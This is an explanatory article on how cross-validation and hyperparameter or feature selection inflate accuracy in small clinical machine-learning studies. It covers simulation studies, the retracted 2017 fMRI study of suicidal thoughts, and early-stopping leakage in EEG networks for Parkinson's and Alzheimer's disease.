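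The number of genes probably explains the difference. Parker and colleagues simulated ten, while Varma and Simon simulated 6,000. An average of 19 samples is slightly noisier than an average of 20, so it tends to lie slightly farther from any new sample. This hardly matters with ten genes, but the small differences add up over 6,000. For centroids without shrinkage, a rough calculation gives an error on the left-out sample of about 62% with 6,000 genes and 50.5% with ten. With 6,000 genes, the error falls to about 51% at the strongest shrinkage that Varma and Simon tried. Their 54.2% lies between 51% and 62%.

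More recent work shows that nesting does not remove the problem. *Distributional bias compromises leave-one-out cross-validation* (Austin, Pe'er and Korem, 2025) measured performance by the AUC, the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen case above a randomly chosen control, which is 0.5 at chance. On random data, logistic regression scored by leave-one-out had an average AUC of 0.23, and nested leave-one-out also scored below chance. The AUC is affected more than accuracy because it depends on how predictions from different folds rank against each other, and even a tiny shift in class balance can put them in the wrong order.

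To correct this, researchers also remove one randomly chosen training person from the other class for each person held out. In a study of 15 patients and 15 controls, every network then trains on 14 of each. Austin and colleagues found that this brought the average AUC on random data back to 0.5, and Parker and colleagues had proposed essentially the same fix. When the classes are the same size, holding out one patient and one control together also works.

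Austin and colleagues found that the imbalance most lowers the measured accuracy of strongly regularised models, which are restricted from fitting the training data closely. Tuning by leave-one-out therefore tends to favour weaker regularisation. Because this bias lowers reported accuracy while tuning leakage raises it, a small study with both errors could report roughly the right accuracy by accident.

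### The best of 124 classifiers

Real genes rise and fall together, unlike the simulated ones, which are independent of each other. Boulesteix and Strobl (2009), in *Optimal classifier selection and negative bias in error rate estimation*, kept the real measurements and shuffled the diagnoses. They used a colon cancer dataset with 40 tumours and 22 normal tissues, and a prostate cancer dataset with 52 tumours and 50 normal tissues. They made 20 shuffled versions of each, so that the genes could no longer predict the diagnosis.

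To imitate a researcher who tries many approaches, they then combined ten classification methods with different numbers of genes, ways of ranking the genes and parameter values. This gave 124 variants, and they scored each by five-fold cross-validation. The median error over all variants and shuffles was 43% for the colon data and 52% for the prostate data. The median error of the best variant was 31% and 41%, so choosing the best variant lowered the apparent error by 12 and 11 percentage points.

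The 31% error is only four percentage points lower than the 35% you would get by always answering "tumour", since two thirds of the colon samples are tumours. Comparing an error rate with 50% is misleading when the classes are unequal.

How much tuning added depended on the method:

| Method and what varied | Colon: typical error | Colon: best variant | Prostate: typical error | Prostate: best variant |
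|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbours, 45 variants | 45% | 33% | 52% | 43% |
| Random forest, 4 variants | 42% | 40% | 54% | 52% |
| All ten methods, 124 variants | 43% | 31% | 52% | 41% |

All figures are medians over the shuffled datasets. Nearest neighbours classifies a sample by the labels of the most similar training samples, and its predictions changed a good deal depending on which genes it received. A random forest averages many decision trees, and the parameter that Boulesteix and Strobl varied made little difference to it. They concluded that the choice of method caused more of the bias than the tuning of any one method. This clearly holds for the colon data, but for the prostate data, fixing the gene selection and varying only the method and a few standard parameters produced about half of the total gain, with a best error of 46%.

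They also ran all 124 variants with the true diagnoses on random subsets of each dataset, from 60% to 95% of the samples. The best error stayed at about 12–13% for colon and 5–6% for prostate whatever the size of the subset, even though each classifier got worse as the sample shrank. Smaller samples also made the scores noisier, so chance lowered the best error more, and the two effects roughly cancelled.

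### Fifty-five autism studies

If luck can hide the loss of accuracy that comes with a small sample, small published studies might report accuracy as high as large ones, or higher. Vabalas, Gowen and colleagues (2019), in *Machine learning algorithm validation with a limited sample size*, tested this on studies that used machine learning to distinguish autistic from non-autistic people. They found 55 that reported accuracy, most of them based on brain imaging, with a median sample of 80 people. Smaller studies tended to report higher accuracy. The correlation between the logarithm of sample size and accuracy was −0.70, so sample size accounted for about half of the variation in accuracy. The pattern held among brain-imaging studies (−0.64) and among a mixed group of nine others (−0.90).

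Vabalas and colleagues tested whether poor validation could produce this pattern by simulating data with 50 random features and between 20 and 1,000 cases. They repeated each analysis 50 times at every sample size. One pipeline combined an SVM with a method that repeatedly discards the least useful features. The other used logistic regression on the ten features that differed most between the classes.

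The five validation schemes differed in which steps had access to the test cases:

| Scheme | Feature selection used test cases | Tuning used test cases | Result on random data |
|---|---|---|---|
| K-fold after developing the model on all data | Yes | Yes | Clearly above 50%, even with 1,000 cases |
| Only tuning nested | Yes | No | Above 50% at every sample size, for both pipelines |
| Only feature selection nested | No | Yes | Above 50% at 56% of sample sizes for the SVM and 2% for logistic regression |
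| Fully nested | No | No | At chance |
| Single train/test split | No | No | At chance |

For the last two schemes, accuracy did not differ significantly from 50% at 96.5% of the sample sizes, close to the 95% expected with a 5% significance level.

Feature selection on pooled data therefore inflated accuracy much more than tuning on pooled data. The percentages measure how often 50 repetitions were enough to detect a bias, not its size in accuracy points. The 2% for logistic regression is no more than chance would produce, while the 56% for the SVM shows a real effect.

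The logistic regression result is probably due to the grid. Vabalas and colleagues varied the type and strength of a penalty that was weak throughout, so most of their settings would have produced nearly the same model. In a separate test with 100 cases and no nesting, a larger grid raised the SVM's apparent accuracy but not logistic regression's. This is consistent with the best-of-k formula, in which correlation between the settings' scores reduces the inflation.

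Feature selection may not be the larger leak in other study designs. Selecting ten of 50 features leaves a lot of room to fit noise, and Vabalas and colleagues say that tuning could matter more when a study relies less on feature selection. A neural network trained directly on recordings, for example, has no separate selection step but often has many settings to tune.

To illustrate tuning leakage, Vabalas and colleagues generated ten random points and report 81% accuracy on two validation points, compared with 50% in a proper test. But in the 81% version, they trained the classifier itself on all ten points, including the two validation points. The 31-point gap is therefore not an estimate of tuning leakage, because testing on training data is a much more severe error than using the validation points only to choose hyperparameters.

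Their simulation with real signal, in which ten of the 50 features differed between the classes, comes closer to the published pattern. With nested cross-validation, accuracy rose with sample size and levelled off near 77% at about 700 cases. With the fully leaky k-fold scheme, accuracy was highest in small samples, and the classifier often appeared perfect below 60 cases.

### Other reasons small studies score higher

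The simulations show that leakage could have produced the autism pattern, but not that it did. Vabalas and colleagues broke the correlation down by year and type of data, but not by whether each study had nested its tuning and feature selection. At least two other explanations predict the same downward slope.

One is selective publication. Suppose many teams train a model whose true accuracy is 60%, validate it without any leak, and publish only if the result is significantly better than chance. With 30 patients, a team needs at least 20 correct predictions to publish. About 29% of the teams would reach that number, and their average accuracy would be about 70%. With 300 patients, nearly all the teams would publish, and their average would be 60%. The published accuracies would be about ten percentage points higher in the small studies, even though every team used a sound method.

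*Systematic misestimation of machine learning performance in neuroimaging studies of depression* (2021) shows how widely accuracy can vary among small samples of real data, which leaves room for such selection. The researchers had brain scans from 1,868 people, about half with major depression, and reached 61% accuracy on the full dataset. They then imitated small studies by drawing samples of 4 to 150 people. Accuracy reached as high as 95% in samples of 20 and 75% in samples of 100. Both maxima are about three standard errors above 61%, roughly what chance should produce as the highest of many draws. If a field published mainly the results that were high by chance, it would show the same pattern as the autism studies without any leak.

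The other explanation is that small studies recruit more uniform patients. A single clinic might scan 30 young men with the same subtype of a disorder, all on one machine, while a study of 1,000 people has to combine sites, ages and symptoms. A model may really be more accurate within the narrow group, but would then be less accurate on a broader one. *Detecting Neuroimaging Biomarkers for Psychiatric Disorders* (2016) raises both explanations for schizophrenia studies, where accuracy also fell as sample size grew and was lower in independent replication samples.

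Attempts to separate the two have been inconclusive. *Using Machine Learning and Structural Neuroimaging to Detect First Episode Psychosis* (2019) found correlations between sample size and accuracy of −0.41 for established schizophrenia and −0.59 for first episodes after removing an outlier. It also found a lopsided distribution of results, a common sign of selective publication. A 2021 meta-analysis, *Magnetic resonance imaging for individual prediction of treatment response*, found a similar negative correlation for depression. It could not distinguish selective publication from the effect of more varied patients in large samples, although unpublished and informally published studies gave no sign that negative results were missing.

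These explanations can all be true at once. Reanalysing the same studies with every step nested would remove only the part of the advantage due to leakage. Testing the finished models on new patients of the same narrow kind would also remove the part due to lucky samples, and any remaining advantage would come from the uniformity of the patients. The correlation of −0.70 doesn't show how much each explanation contributes, so it is weak evidence about how much leakage inflated the autism results.

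The conditions for leakage are still common. *Multimodal Machine Learning Approaches to Detect Attention-Deficit/Hyperactivity Disorder (ADHD)*, a 2026 review, found that most studies had fewer than 100 participants and that researchers frequently selected features on the full dataset before splitting it.

### How noisy a fair score remains

Nesting does not remove the ordinary noise of a small sample, as the invented study showed. In *Cross-validation failure*, Varoquaux (2017) estimated the error bars of cross-validation in brain imaging at about ±10 percentage points for 100 samples. The coin-toss formula gives nearly the same 95% interval for a model at 50% accuracy, ±9.8 points, and widens it to ±18 points for 30 patients. Varoquaux also warned that the standard error across folds, which many papers report, strongly underestimates the uncertainty.

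Part of the noise comes from the random division into folds. Steinert, Ruf and colleagues (2024), in *A refined approach for evaluating small datasets via binary classification*, ran nested cross-validation five times on the same data, changing only the random seed. They predicted physics students' answers to one test question from their other answers, and scored the predictions by the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect prediction.

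| Students | Lowest of five nested runs | Highest of five nested runs |
|---|---|---|
| 515 | 0.32 | 0.40 |
| 50 | 0.29 | 0.52 |
| 25 | 0.00 | 0.40 |

When the two answers are about equally common, a coefficient of 0.40 corresponds to roughly 70% accuracy. With 25 students, changing only the random seed could therefore move the model's apparent accuracy from chance to about 70%.

Accuracy measured on a single split into training and test data can vary just as much. Steinert and colleagues trained an SVM on a standard breast cancer dataset of 569 patients, holding out a fifth of them at random, and repeated this five times. The accuracy ranged from 89% to 96%. Another paper compared five algorithms on a single split of the same data. Their scores all lay between 94% and 97%, so the ranking could easily have been due to the choice of split.

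Steinert and colleagues recommend repeating nested cross-validation with different folds and reporting the average. This reduces only the noise from the choice of folds. More of the noise usually comes from which patients happened to enter the study, and repetition can't reduce that. Parker and colleagues compared single and ten-times-repeated cross-validation on simulated data and found that repetition reduced the standard deviation only moderately, because most of the variation lay between datasets. An average over 100 nested runs on 30 patients would look very stable and still be off by many points, so its uncertainty interval has to reflect the number of patients, not the number of runs.

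### Permutation tests

With this much noise, a score of 65% could be due to chance. *The Decoding Toolbox (TDT)*, a paper on software for analysing brain scans, advises against checking this with a binomial test because cross-validated accuracies do not follow the binomial distribution. The test treats each prediction as an independent coin toss, but the training sets overlap, so the predictions are not independent and the test can give too many false positives.

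A permutation test makes no such assumption. The researchers shuffle the diagnoses and rerun the analysis many times, as in the negative control described earlier. The p-value is the share of scores at least as high as the one from the true diagnoses, counting the true result as one of the shuffles. It estimates how often the procedure would do this well if the data contained no information about the disease. Steinert and colleagues describe it as the probability that there is no real relationship, which is a common misreading.

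Researchers must repeat the tuning each time they shuffle the diagnoses. *Spectral and Directed Connectivity EEG Markers for Classifying Alzheimer's Disease* (2026) shuffled the diagnoses 1,000 times and reran the complete nested procedure each time, including feature selection and hyperparameter tuning. If it had instead tuned once on the true diagnoses, kept those settings and shuffled only for the final cross-validation, the real score would have benefited from settings chosen to suit the true diagnoses, while the shuffled scores would not. The p-value would then have been too small.

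Done properly, the test works even for a flat design, because each shuffled score includes the same advantage from picking the best configuration. Boulesteix and Strobl suggested reporting results this way. For the colon data, a researcher would write that the best error was 11%, against 31% for the best of the same 124 variants on shuffled diagnoses. The comparison shows that the genes carry information about the diagnosis, but 11% still isn't a fair estimate of the error on new patients, because it is the lowest error among the 124 variants.

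The test also accounts for the below-chance bias of leave-one-out, because the shuffled scores suffer from it too.

The number of shuffles limits how small a p-value can be. Steinert and colleagues used 50 shuffles for their real datasets, so their lowest possible p-value was 1/51, or about 0.02. They recommend at least 999. They also found that averaging the five nested runs inside each shuffle was better than running five separate tests and averaging the p-values. With 25 students, the first method gave a p-value of 0.15 and the second gave 0.35.

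Small studies can still miss real effects. Steinert and colleagues simulated two classes that differed by a fifth of a standard deviation on each of ten features, so even the best possible classifier would be right only about 62% of the time. With repeated nested cross-validation and 100 shuffles, the average p-value was above 0.30 at 50 cases and did not fall below 0.05 until about 230 cases.

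## The retracted brain-scan study of suicidal thoughts

It is usually hard to tell how much a leak inflated the accuracy reported in a published clinical study, because the true accuracy is unknown, unlike in a simulation on random data. A 2017 study of suicidal thoughts is unusually well documented. Its authors released their data and part of their code, two other groups reran the analysis, and the authors then confirmed the fault and retracted the paper.

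Marcel Adam Just, a psychologist at Carnegie Mellon University, and David Brent, a psychiatrist at the University of Pittsburgh, led the study, published in *Nature Human Behaviour*. They scanned young adults who were thinking about 30 words, using functional MRI, which tracks blood flow as a sign of brain activity. Rea (2017) described ten of the words as death-related, ten as positive and ten as negative in a university announcement, *Brain Imaging Science Identifies Individuals With Suicidal Thoughts*.

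In a leave-one-subject-out (LOSO) test on the main analysis's 34 participants, the team's classifier correctly identified 15 of 17 people with suicidal thoughts and 16 of 17 healthy controls, an accuracy of 91%. Random guessing would get 31 or more of the 34 right about four times in ten million. The team based its reported p-value, below one in a million, on this kind of calculation.

### How the search chose six words and five regions

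The classifier was a Gaussian naive Bayes model, which estimates the average of each measurement in each group, then combines the measurements as if they were unrelated. It has no learning rate, dropout rate or batch size to tune. The team instead selected features, which were words and brain regions.

Each measurement was the average activity in one brain region while a person thought about one word. With 30 words and about 25 regions, each person had roughly 750 measurements. The final classifier used six words (death, cruelty, trouble, carefree, good and praise) and five regions, or 30 measurements per person.

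The team found roughly 25 candidate regions by looking for voxels, small blocks of brain tissue, that responded to the words similarly each time the words appeared. They left the test person out of this step in every fold, so it leaked no test data. Test data leaked in the next step, when they cut 30 words to six and 25 regions to five.

They did this with a forward stepwise search. For the words, the search started with the single word that gave the most accurate classification, "death". It then tried "death" with each of the other 29 words, kept the best pair, and continued adding words this way until another would have lowered the accuracy. The team used a similar procedure for the regions. Verstynen and Kording (2023), in *Overfitting to 'predict' suicidal ideation*, concluded from the study's description that the search had used the data of all 34 participants.

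There are 593,775 ways to choose six words from 30 and 53,130 ways to choose five regions from 25, or about 31.5 billion combinations. If each combination classified the 34 people by independent coin tosses, about 12,000 would reach 91% accuracy by luck. The combinations overlap heavily, so the real number could be quite different, but a p-value that assumes the classifier was chosen in advance means little after a search of so many combinations.

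A stepwise search scores only a tiny fraction of the possible combinations. It needs about 320 scores to reach six words and five regions and find that adding another doesn't help. On pure noise, if the 30 single-word scores were independent, the best word would be expected to classify about 68% of 34 people correctly. Every pair tried in the second step contains that word, so the pairs start well above 50%, and the best pair adds some luck of its own. A stepwise search can therefore reach a higher accuracy by chance than the same number of unrelated tries.

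Choosing words this way is the same kind of error as tuning a dropout rate on all patients, because the reported score comes from the same people whose diagnoses guided the choices. The team stated that a cross-validated classification needs no correction for multiple comparisons. That is true only if the cross-validation repeats every choice, and theirs did not repeat the word search.

The gap between 91% and a fair score in this study is a poor guide to how much tuning a learning rate would inflate accuracy. A grid of 27 configurations offers far fewer choices than selecting from 30 words and 25 regions, and its scores are probably more closely correlated. In simulations by Vabalas and colleagues, feature selection on pooled data also inflated accuracy more than tuning did.

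### Checks that reused the same people

The 2017 paper reported several other tests that seemed to support the main result. In one, the team trained the classifier on nine people from each group and tested it on the other eight, and the accuracy averaged 76% over 1,000 random divisions. But this test used the six words and five regions that the team had already chosen with everyone's data, so it has the same flaw as the frozen-settings design in the worked example.

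Another test used people who had played no part in the search. The team had scanned 79 participants and excluded 45 from the main analysis, mostly because a classifier could not tell well enough from their scans which word they were thinking about. The team then applied the finished classifier to the 21 excluded people with suicidal thoughts, reported an accuracy of 87%, and called this a replication.

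The 21 people were new, but the controls were the same 17 as before, and the classifier again placed the same 16 of them correctly. The only new evidence is that it assigned 17 of the 21 excluded people to the suicidal group, which would also have happened if it assigned most poor-quality scans to that group. Scoring the 24 excluded controls would have tested this. Dukart et al. (2021) made this objection in a commentary in the same journal and said that the omission prevented any interpretation of how far the result depended on the initial exclusions.

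The paper also reported a second classifier, which separated the nine people who had attempted suicide from the eight who had only thought about it. It got 16 of 17 right, or 94%. The team had chosen its three words and three brain regions with the same stepwise procedure. They then applied it to the 21 excluded people, some of whom had attempted suicide, so both groups in this test were new. It classified 13 correctly, or 62%. Random guessing would do at least that well about one time in five. The noisier scans may explain part of the drop, but a leaky search would also produce a drop like this.

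A third classifier used emotions instead of raw activity. The team estimated how strongly each of the six words evoked sadness, shame, anger and pride, and classified the 34 people from those estimates with 85% accuracy. They had signatures for nine emotions and chose these four because they gave the highest accuracy. This was another search on the same 34 people, in addition to the search for words, and there are 126 ways to choose four emotions from nine.

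### The reanalysis, row by row

Timothy Verstynen, who works at Just's university, and Konrad Kording of the University of Pennsylvania reran the team's classifier with different sets of words and regions. The counts below are derived from the percentages they reported.

| Words | Regions | Correct out of 34 | LOSO accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 6 chosen in 2017 | The 5 chosen in 2017 | 31 | 91% |
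| All 30 | The 5 chosen in 2017 | 20 | 59% |
| The 6 chosen in 2017 | All, about 25 | 22 | 65% |
| All 30 | All, about 25 | 14 | 41% |
| 1, from a new stepwise search | 2, from the same search | 11 | 32% |

The published accuracy depended on which words and brain regions the classifier was given. The classifier and the data were not the problem, since the first row reproduces the published result.

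Accuracy fell by 32 points with all 30 words and the five chosen regions, and by 26 points with the six chosen words and all the regions. Both scores are still biased, because each uses either words or regions that the team chose with everyone's data. Even so, neither is clearly above chance. Random guessing would match or beat the first score, 20 correct, about 20% of the time, and the second, 22 correct, about 6% of the time.

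The fourth row drops both selections. Verstynen and Kording call this the only truly unbiased model that the data allow. Its accuracy is 41%, or 14 correct out of 34, which is only three fewer than guessing would average. Leave-one-out scores also tend to fall below 50% when the groups are the same size and the signal is weak, so Verstynen and Kording's description of the result as well below chance is too strong.

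The 41% result also doesn't prove that the scans contain no information about suicidal thoughts. This version of the classifier was trained on 33 people, with about 750 measurements per person. Naive Bayes treats every measurement as independent evidence, so hundreds of useless ones could easily outweigh a few useful ones.

The last row, the hardest to interpret, comes from Verstynen and Kording's own stepwise search, which chose the word "vitality" and two regions, only one of which was among the original five. A search on all participants should inflate accuracy, yet the original classifier got only 32% with these features. This is probably because they searched with logistic regression, a different type of classifier, and in three separate stages. They chose the word using average activity over all regions, and chose the regions for each group using all 30 words. No stage scored the final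 combination with the classifier they eventually used. A search based on a reasonable reading of the paper's description therefore did not recover the published features, but the 32% does not measure how much the original search inflated the score.

Verstynen and Kording could not repeat the original search because the team had released the code for the classifier but not for selecting the features. They say they could not be entirely sure how the team had chosen the six words. They also conclude that no combination of features gives an accuracy near the published one, but this conclusion can only refer to the four alternatives in their table.

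A nested analysis, repeating the stepwise search with each of the 34 people held out in turn, would have been more informative. Verstynen and Kording argue that the sample is too small to find one consistent set of words and regions without using everyone. That is a good reason to distrust the six words as a biological marker, but a nested estimate doesn't require the 34 searches to select the same words and regions. Neither Verstynen and Kording nor Dukart et al. reported a nested estimate.

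### Six settings at their best values

Dukart et al. had looked at other choices in the same code that resemble hyperparameters more closely than the words and regions do. These include the minimum size of a voxel cluster, the largest radius a cluster could have before the software split it, and the number of voxels the analysis started from. The original team had also manually copied a cluster for one control participant, a choice specific to this dataset.

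Dukart et al. changed six such choices one at a time. In every case the team's value gave the highest accuracy, and even small changes often lowered it a lot. According to the team's paper and the comments in the code, the team had set all six without any search.

This looks like undisclosed tuning, but there is a more innocent explanation. If the team chose the six words and five regions while these settings were in place, the words and regions would fit the clusters that the settings produced. Changing any setting would spoil that fit, even if nobody had ever tried another value. The result is consistent with both explanations, and under either one the accuracy was specific to this dataset.

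They also shuffled the group labels 800 times and estimated the uncertainty in the accuracy at about 20%. Treating the classifications of the 34 people as coin tosses gives a similar figure, ±17 points. The shuffles used the team's default settings and did not repeat the search for words and regions, so they measure the ordinary noise of a small sample, not the inflation caused by the search.

### From the first reviews to the retraction

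Reviewers doubted the result before the journal published it, according to *How a now-retracted study got published in the first place*, a Retraction Watch article written with the health news site STAT that draws on the journal's review records. Three experts reviewed the manuscript in early 2017, and two of them called the accuracy "impressively high" but criticised the work in detail. In the second round, one of them objected that the authors had "cherry-picked" 34 participants from 79, and the other wanted a replication in new people without "fudge factors".

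The chief editor rejected the manuscript in July 2017 and offered to consider a revision with an independent sample. The journal published the paper in October without that sample. The records contain no reason for the change, and the journal declined to discuss it. The objections that Retraction Watch describes concern the exclusions and the missing new sample, not the stepwise search.

Just and Brent also used the findings in a grant application to the US National Institute of Mental Health, which awarded them $3.8 million over five years for a larger study. The NIH grant record, *Imaging the Suicide Mind using Neurosemantic Signatures*, gives June 2018 as the start date. In 2018, two researchers criticised the paper in a letter to the journal. Just et al. agreed in *Reply to 'Neural signatures to emotion-related word stimuli may vary'* that the work needed a larger sample and said that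 such a study was under way.

Verstynen came back to the paper in 2020 while looking for examples for a data science course. Retraction Watch's *High-profile paper that used AI to identify suicide risk from brain scans* describes what followed. The first email to the researchers, in April 2020, described the failed replication and the suspected leak. They replied only to say thanks. Verstynen and Kording then went to the journal, which received their commentary on 1 September 2020. In March 2021 they posted a preprint with the same five results, *A critical reappraisal of predicting suicidal ideation using fMRI* (Verstynen and Körding, 2021). In it they write that the analysis "employs feature hacking", their term for choosing features by their performance on the test cases. In the published version, they write more cautiously that leakage somewhere in the feature selection probably inflated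 the results.

The authors wrote a reply, and both pieces went through peer review. Verstynen and Kording heard little for a long time. In January 2023 they pressed the editor and eventually learned that the journal would publish their commentary and that the authors would retract the paper instead of publishing their reply. The commentary appeared on 6 April 2023, three years after the first email and six days after the grant's recorded end date.

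Just and colleagues had found the fault while revising that reply. In *Retraction Note*, Just, Pan and colleagues (2023) wrote that the stepwise method had overestimated the accuracy because "the features of the classifier were tuned to that particular dataset". This confirmed the main point, which Verstynen and Kording had only been able to infer. Just and colleagues added that they aimed to show the approach's predictive value with new data and analyses in an independent publication. In a statement to Retraction Watch, Just said that the error had exaggerated the strength of the finding but that "the main effect is present and clearly reliable".

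Simon Eickhoff, senior author on the 2021 commentary, told Retraction Watch that he saw no fundamental difference between his concerns and the later ones, and that he would have preferred to keep the article online alongside the criticisms rather than retract it.

### The larger sample

Just, Mason and colleagues published the promised study, *Neural Representations of Death-Related Concepts Identify Conceptual Alteration of Self*, in Human Brain Mapping in March 2026. According to Dolan's (2026) news report, *How "mindreading" AI detects hidden suicidal thoughts*, they analysed 89 young adults with suicidal thoughts and 65 healthy controls, and the classifier classified about 57 to 61% of them correctly.

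The researchers did not test the 2017 classifier. They used 28 words and focused on brain regions that earlier studies had linked to thinking about oneself. Choosing regions this way avoids the 2017 fault, provided that nobody adjusted the choice after seeing the accuracy.

The results also count against the words chosen in 2017. In the new sample, the suicide-related words separated the groups, but the positive and negative words did no better than chance. Five of the six words in the 2017 classifier were positive or negative, and only "death" came from the suicide-related list. The new classifier still worked with only "death" and "funeral".

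How much signal remains depends on how the researchers calculated accuracy, which Dolan does not explain. Of the participants, 89 had suicidal thoughts and 65 did not, so always answering "suicidal thoughts" would be right 58% of the time, and a plain accuracy of 57 to 61% would be almost worthless. If the figure is instead the average of the accuracies in the two groups, chance is 50% and the result, about two to three standard errors higher, is weak but possibly real. The researchers also excluded another 77 participants, a third of everyone they scanned, because their attention had wandered in the scanner, so the accuracy applies only to people who can concentrate on the task. Just told Dolan that the method is not currently practical for routine screening.

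## Deep networks reading EEG in Parkinson's and Alzheimer's disease

In the 2017 brain-scan study, the researchers deliberately searched for the words and regions that classified best. Researchers who train neural networks on small clinical datasets often run a similar search without thinking of it as one, because the software decides how long to train. Del Pup, Zanola and colleagues (2025), in *The role of data partitioning on the performance of EEG-based deep learning*, trained more than 100,000 networks to measure the effect, using EEG recordings from people with Parkinson's disease and dementia.

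### Stopping at the right epoch

EEG, recorded through electrodes on the scalp, is attractive for diagnosis because it is cheap and harmless, but the signal differs a lot from person to person. In the dementia data that Del Pup and colleagues used, a four-second window has 19 channels with 500 values each, or 9,500 numbers. A convolutional network learns short filters, slides them along the channels and predicts the diagnosis from their output.

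An epoch is one pass through all the training windows. In the early epochs, the network usually improves on new people as well as on the training data. Later it begins to fit quirks of the training recordings, so its loss (the error that training tries to reduce) keeps falling on the training data but rises on new people's data. Researchers must choose the number of epochs, so it is a hyperparameter like the dropout rate. *A Troubling Analysis of Reproducibility and Progress in Recommender Systems Research* (2019) treats it as one, and reports published code in which researchers had chosen the number of epochs using the test data.

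Early stopping automates the choice of epoch. After each epoch, the software calculates the loss on a validation set and saves the weights if the loss is the lowest so far. Del Pup and colleagues trained for at most 100 epochs, stopped when the validation loss had not improved for 15, and then restored the weights with the lowest loss.

*How to avoid machine learning pitfalls* (2021), a guide for academic researchers, recommends a separate validation set for early stopping, as for any other tuning. But a plain LOSO design has only training people and one test person, so many researchers also use the test person to decide when to stop training.

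In the seventh fold of the invented study, the network trains on 29 people, and after each epoch the software checks its loss on patient 7. If the loss is lowest after epoch 12, the software restores the weights from that epoch, and the researchers report how well that network classifies patient 7. For patient 8, the best epoch might be 31. In every fold, the test person's diagnosis determines which of up to 100 versions of the network the researchers score, even though nobody runs a grid search and the network never trains on that person's windows.

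### Five ways to split the same recordings

Del Pup and colleagues set up three tasks from public datasets:

- In the Parkinson's task, a network separates 40 patients who had paused their medication from 41 healthy people, using about 106 windows per person.
- The Alzheimer's task has three classes, with 36 people with Alzheimer's disease, 23 with frontotemporal dementia and 29 healthy controls. Each person contributes about 196 windows.
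- In the movement task, 106 healthy people open and close the left or right fist, or imagine doing so. The network has to tell these four actions apart.

They trained four well-known architectures on each task. ShallowConvNet, EEGNet and DeepConvNet are related convolutional networks of different depths, and T-ResNet is a much deeper one with over a million weights. They scored all four with five validation schemes, deliberately keeping the early-stopping leak in the schemes that usually have it.

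| Scheme | Held out for the score | Decides when training stops | Networks per architecture, Parkinson's task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Record-wise, ten folds | Random windows | The same windows | 10 |
| Subject-wise, ten folds | 8 to 11 people | The same people | 10 |
| LOSO | One person | The same person | 81 |
| Nested, ten outer and ten inner folds | 8 to 11 people | 7 to 10 other people | 100 |
| Nested LOSO | One person | One other person | 6,480 |

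Unlike in the worked example, the inner loop here chooses only the stopping epoch, not a configuration. Every inner network then classifies the test people, and all of these results count. The researchers don't retrain on everyone outside the test set, because that would leave no one whose data could show when to stop training.

### LOSO against nested LOSO

The paper's results table gives the median LOSO accuracy and the relative change under nesting. On the Alzheimer's task, DeepConvNet's accuracy fell by 42.13%, from 90.62% to 52.44%. ShallowConvNet's fell by 28.51%, from 88.19% to 63.05%. The table below converts the relative changes to accuracies for all twelve comparisons.

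| Task | Network | LOSO | Nested LOSO | Fall in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parkinson's | ShallowConvNet | 99.4% | 88.4% | 11.0 |
| Parkinson's | EEGNet | 97.8% | 76.7% | 21.2 |
| Parkinson's | DeepConvNet | 100.0% | 81.7% | 18.3 |
| Parkinson's | T-ResNet | 91.4% | 70.2% | 21.2 |
| Alzheimer's | ShallowConvNet | 88.2% | 63.1% | 25.1 |
| Alzheimer's | EEGNet | 94.4% | 60.0% | 34.5 |
| Alzheimer's | DeepConvNet | 90.6% | 52.4% | 38.2 |
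| Alzheimer's | T-ResNet | 73.9% | 45.2% | 28.8 |
| Movement | ShallowConvNet | 59.0% | 53.6% | 5.4 |
| Movement | EEGNet | 54.1% | 52.3% | 1.8 |
| Movement | DeepConvNet | 58.9% | 52.4% | 6.5 |
| Movement | T-ResNet | 48.9% | 46.0% | 2.9 |

A team that trusted LOSO would choose a weaker network as well as overstate its accuracy. Under LOSO, it would pick DeepConvNet for Parkinson's disease, with a median of 100%. For Alzheimer's disease, Del Pup and colleagues also name DeepConvNet as the best network under LOSO, but their table shows EEGNet higher, at 94.42%. Under nesting, ShallowConvNet ranks first on both tasks, although it ranked third on the Alzheimer's task under LOSO.

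Del Pup and colleagues calculated the share of each person's windows that the network classified correctly, and the table gives the medians of these shares. These medians can be far from the network's accuracy in the two disease tasks, where many people score close to 0% or 100% because a network tends to give all of one person's windows the same label. For example, a network that called everyone healthy would be right about 41 of the 81 people in the Parkinson's task, so its median would be 100% and its accuracy 51%.

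On the Parkinson's task, DeepConvNet's nested LOSO median is 82%, but with ten outer and ten inner folds its median balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies in each class) was 53%, barely better than guessing. A median can also move a long way when a model goes from mostly right to mostly wrong on a few people. For DeepConvNet on the Alzheimer's task, the upper quartile fell only from 99% to 93% under nesting, while the lower quartile fell from 36% to 5%. The average accuracy may well have dropped by less than the median's 38 points.

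### Why one person is such a bad validation set

Del Pup and colleagues say that the network overfits the validation set when data from the same people are used both to decide when to stop training and to compute the score. They don't explain why the effect was so much larger when classifying diseases than when classifying movements. The explanation that follows is an inference from their design.

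In the disease tasks, every window from one person carries the same label. Suppose the EEG contains no information about Parkinson's disease, and the network's answers drift during training, so that it calls nearly every window "patient" after epoch 4 and nearly every window "healthy" after epoch 9. If the test person is a patient, the loss is lowest after epoch 4, so the software restores those weights and the network gets nearly all the windows right. If the test person is healthy, the software restores the weights from epoch 9, and the network again gets nearly all the windows right. LOSO would report almost 100% accuracy even though the network has learned nothing about the disease.

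Tuning a setting such as dropout on everyone at once can't inflate accuracy this much. In the invented study, using either epoch 4 or epoch 9 for all 30 people would give 50%. In a less extreme case, three epochs give unrelated guesses about each person. Choosing the best of the three for the whole group gives about 58% on average, by the formula in the worked example. Choosing separately for each person gives 87.5%, because a person counts as wrong only if all three guesses are wrong.

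The movement task lacks this weakness because each person performed all four actions. A network that favours "left fist" gets more of a person's left-fist windows right and more of their other windows wrong, whatever the epoch. That fits the small falls of 2 to 7 points in this task. But the tasks also differ in other ways. Accuracies vary much less between people in the movement task, so there is less to gain from picking an epoch that happens to score well.

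A comparison within the same task is more informative. With ten folds, the leak remains, but the chosen epoch has to suit eight or more people at once, usually with a mix of diagnoses. The table shows the median balanced accuracies that Del Pup and colleagues report in their supplement for two of the networks, using the study's main random seed.

| Task | Network | Ten folds | Nested ten folds | Fall in points | Fall with LOSO |
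|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parkinson's | ShallowConvNet | 85.4% | 77.1% | 8.3 | 11.0 |
| Parkinson's | DeepConvNet | 53.4% | 53.3% | 0.1 | 18.3 |
| Alzheimer's | ShallowConvNet | 58.1% | 57.1% | 1.0 | 25.1 |
| Alzheimer's | DeepConvNet | 58.8% | 54.4% | 4.4 | 38.2 |
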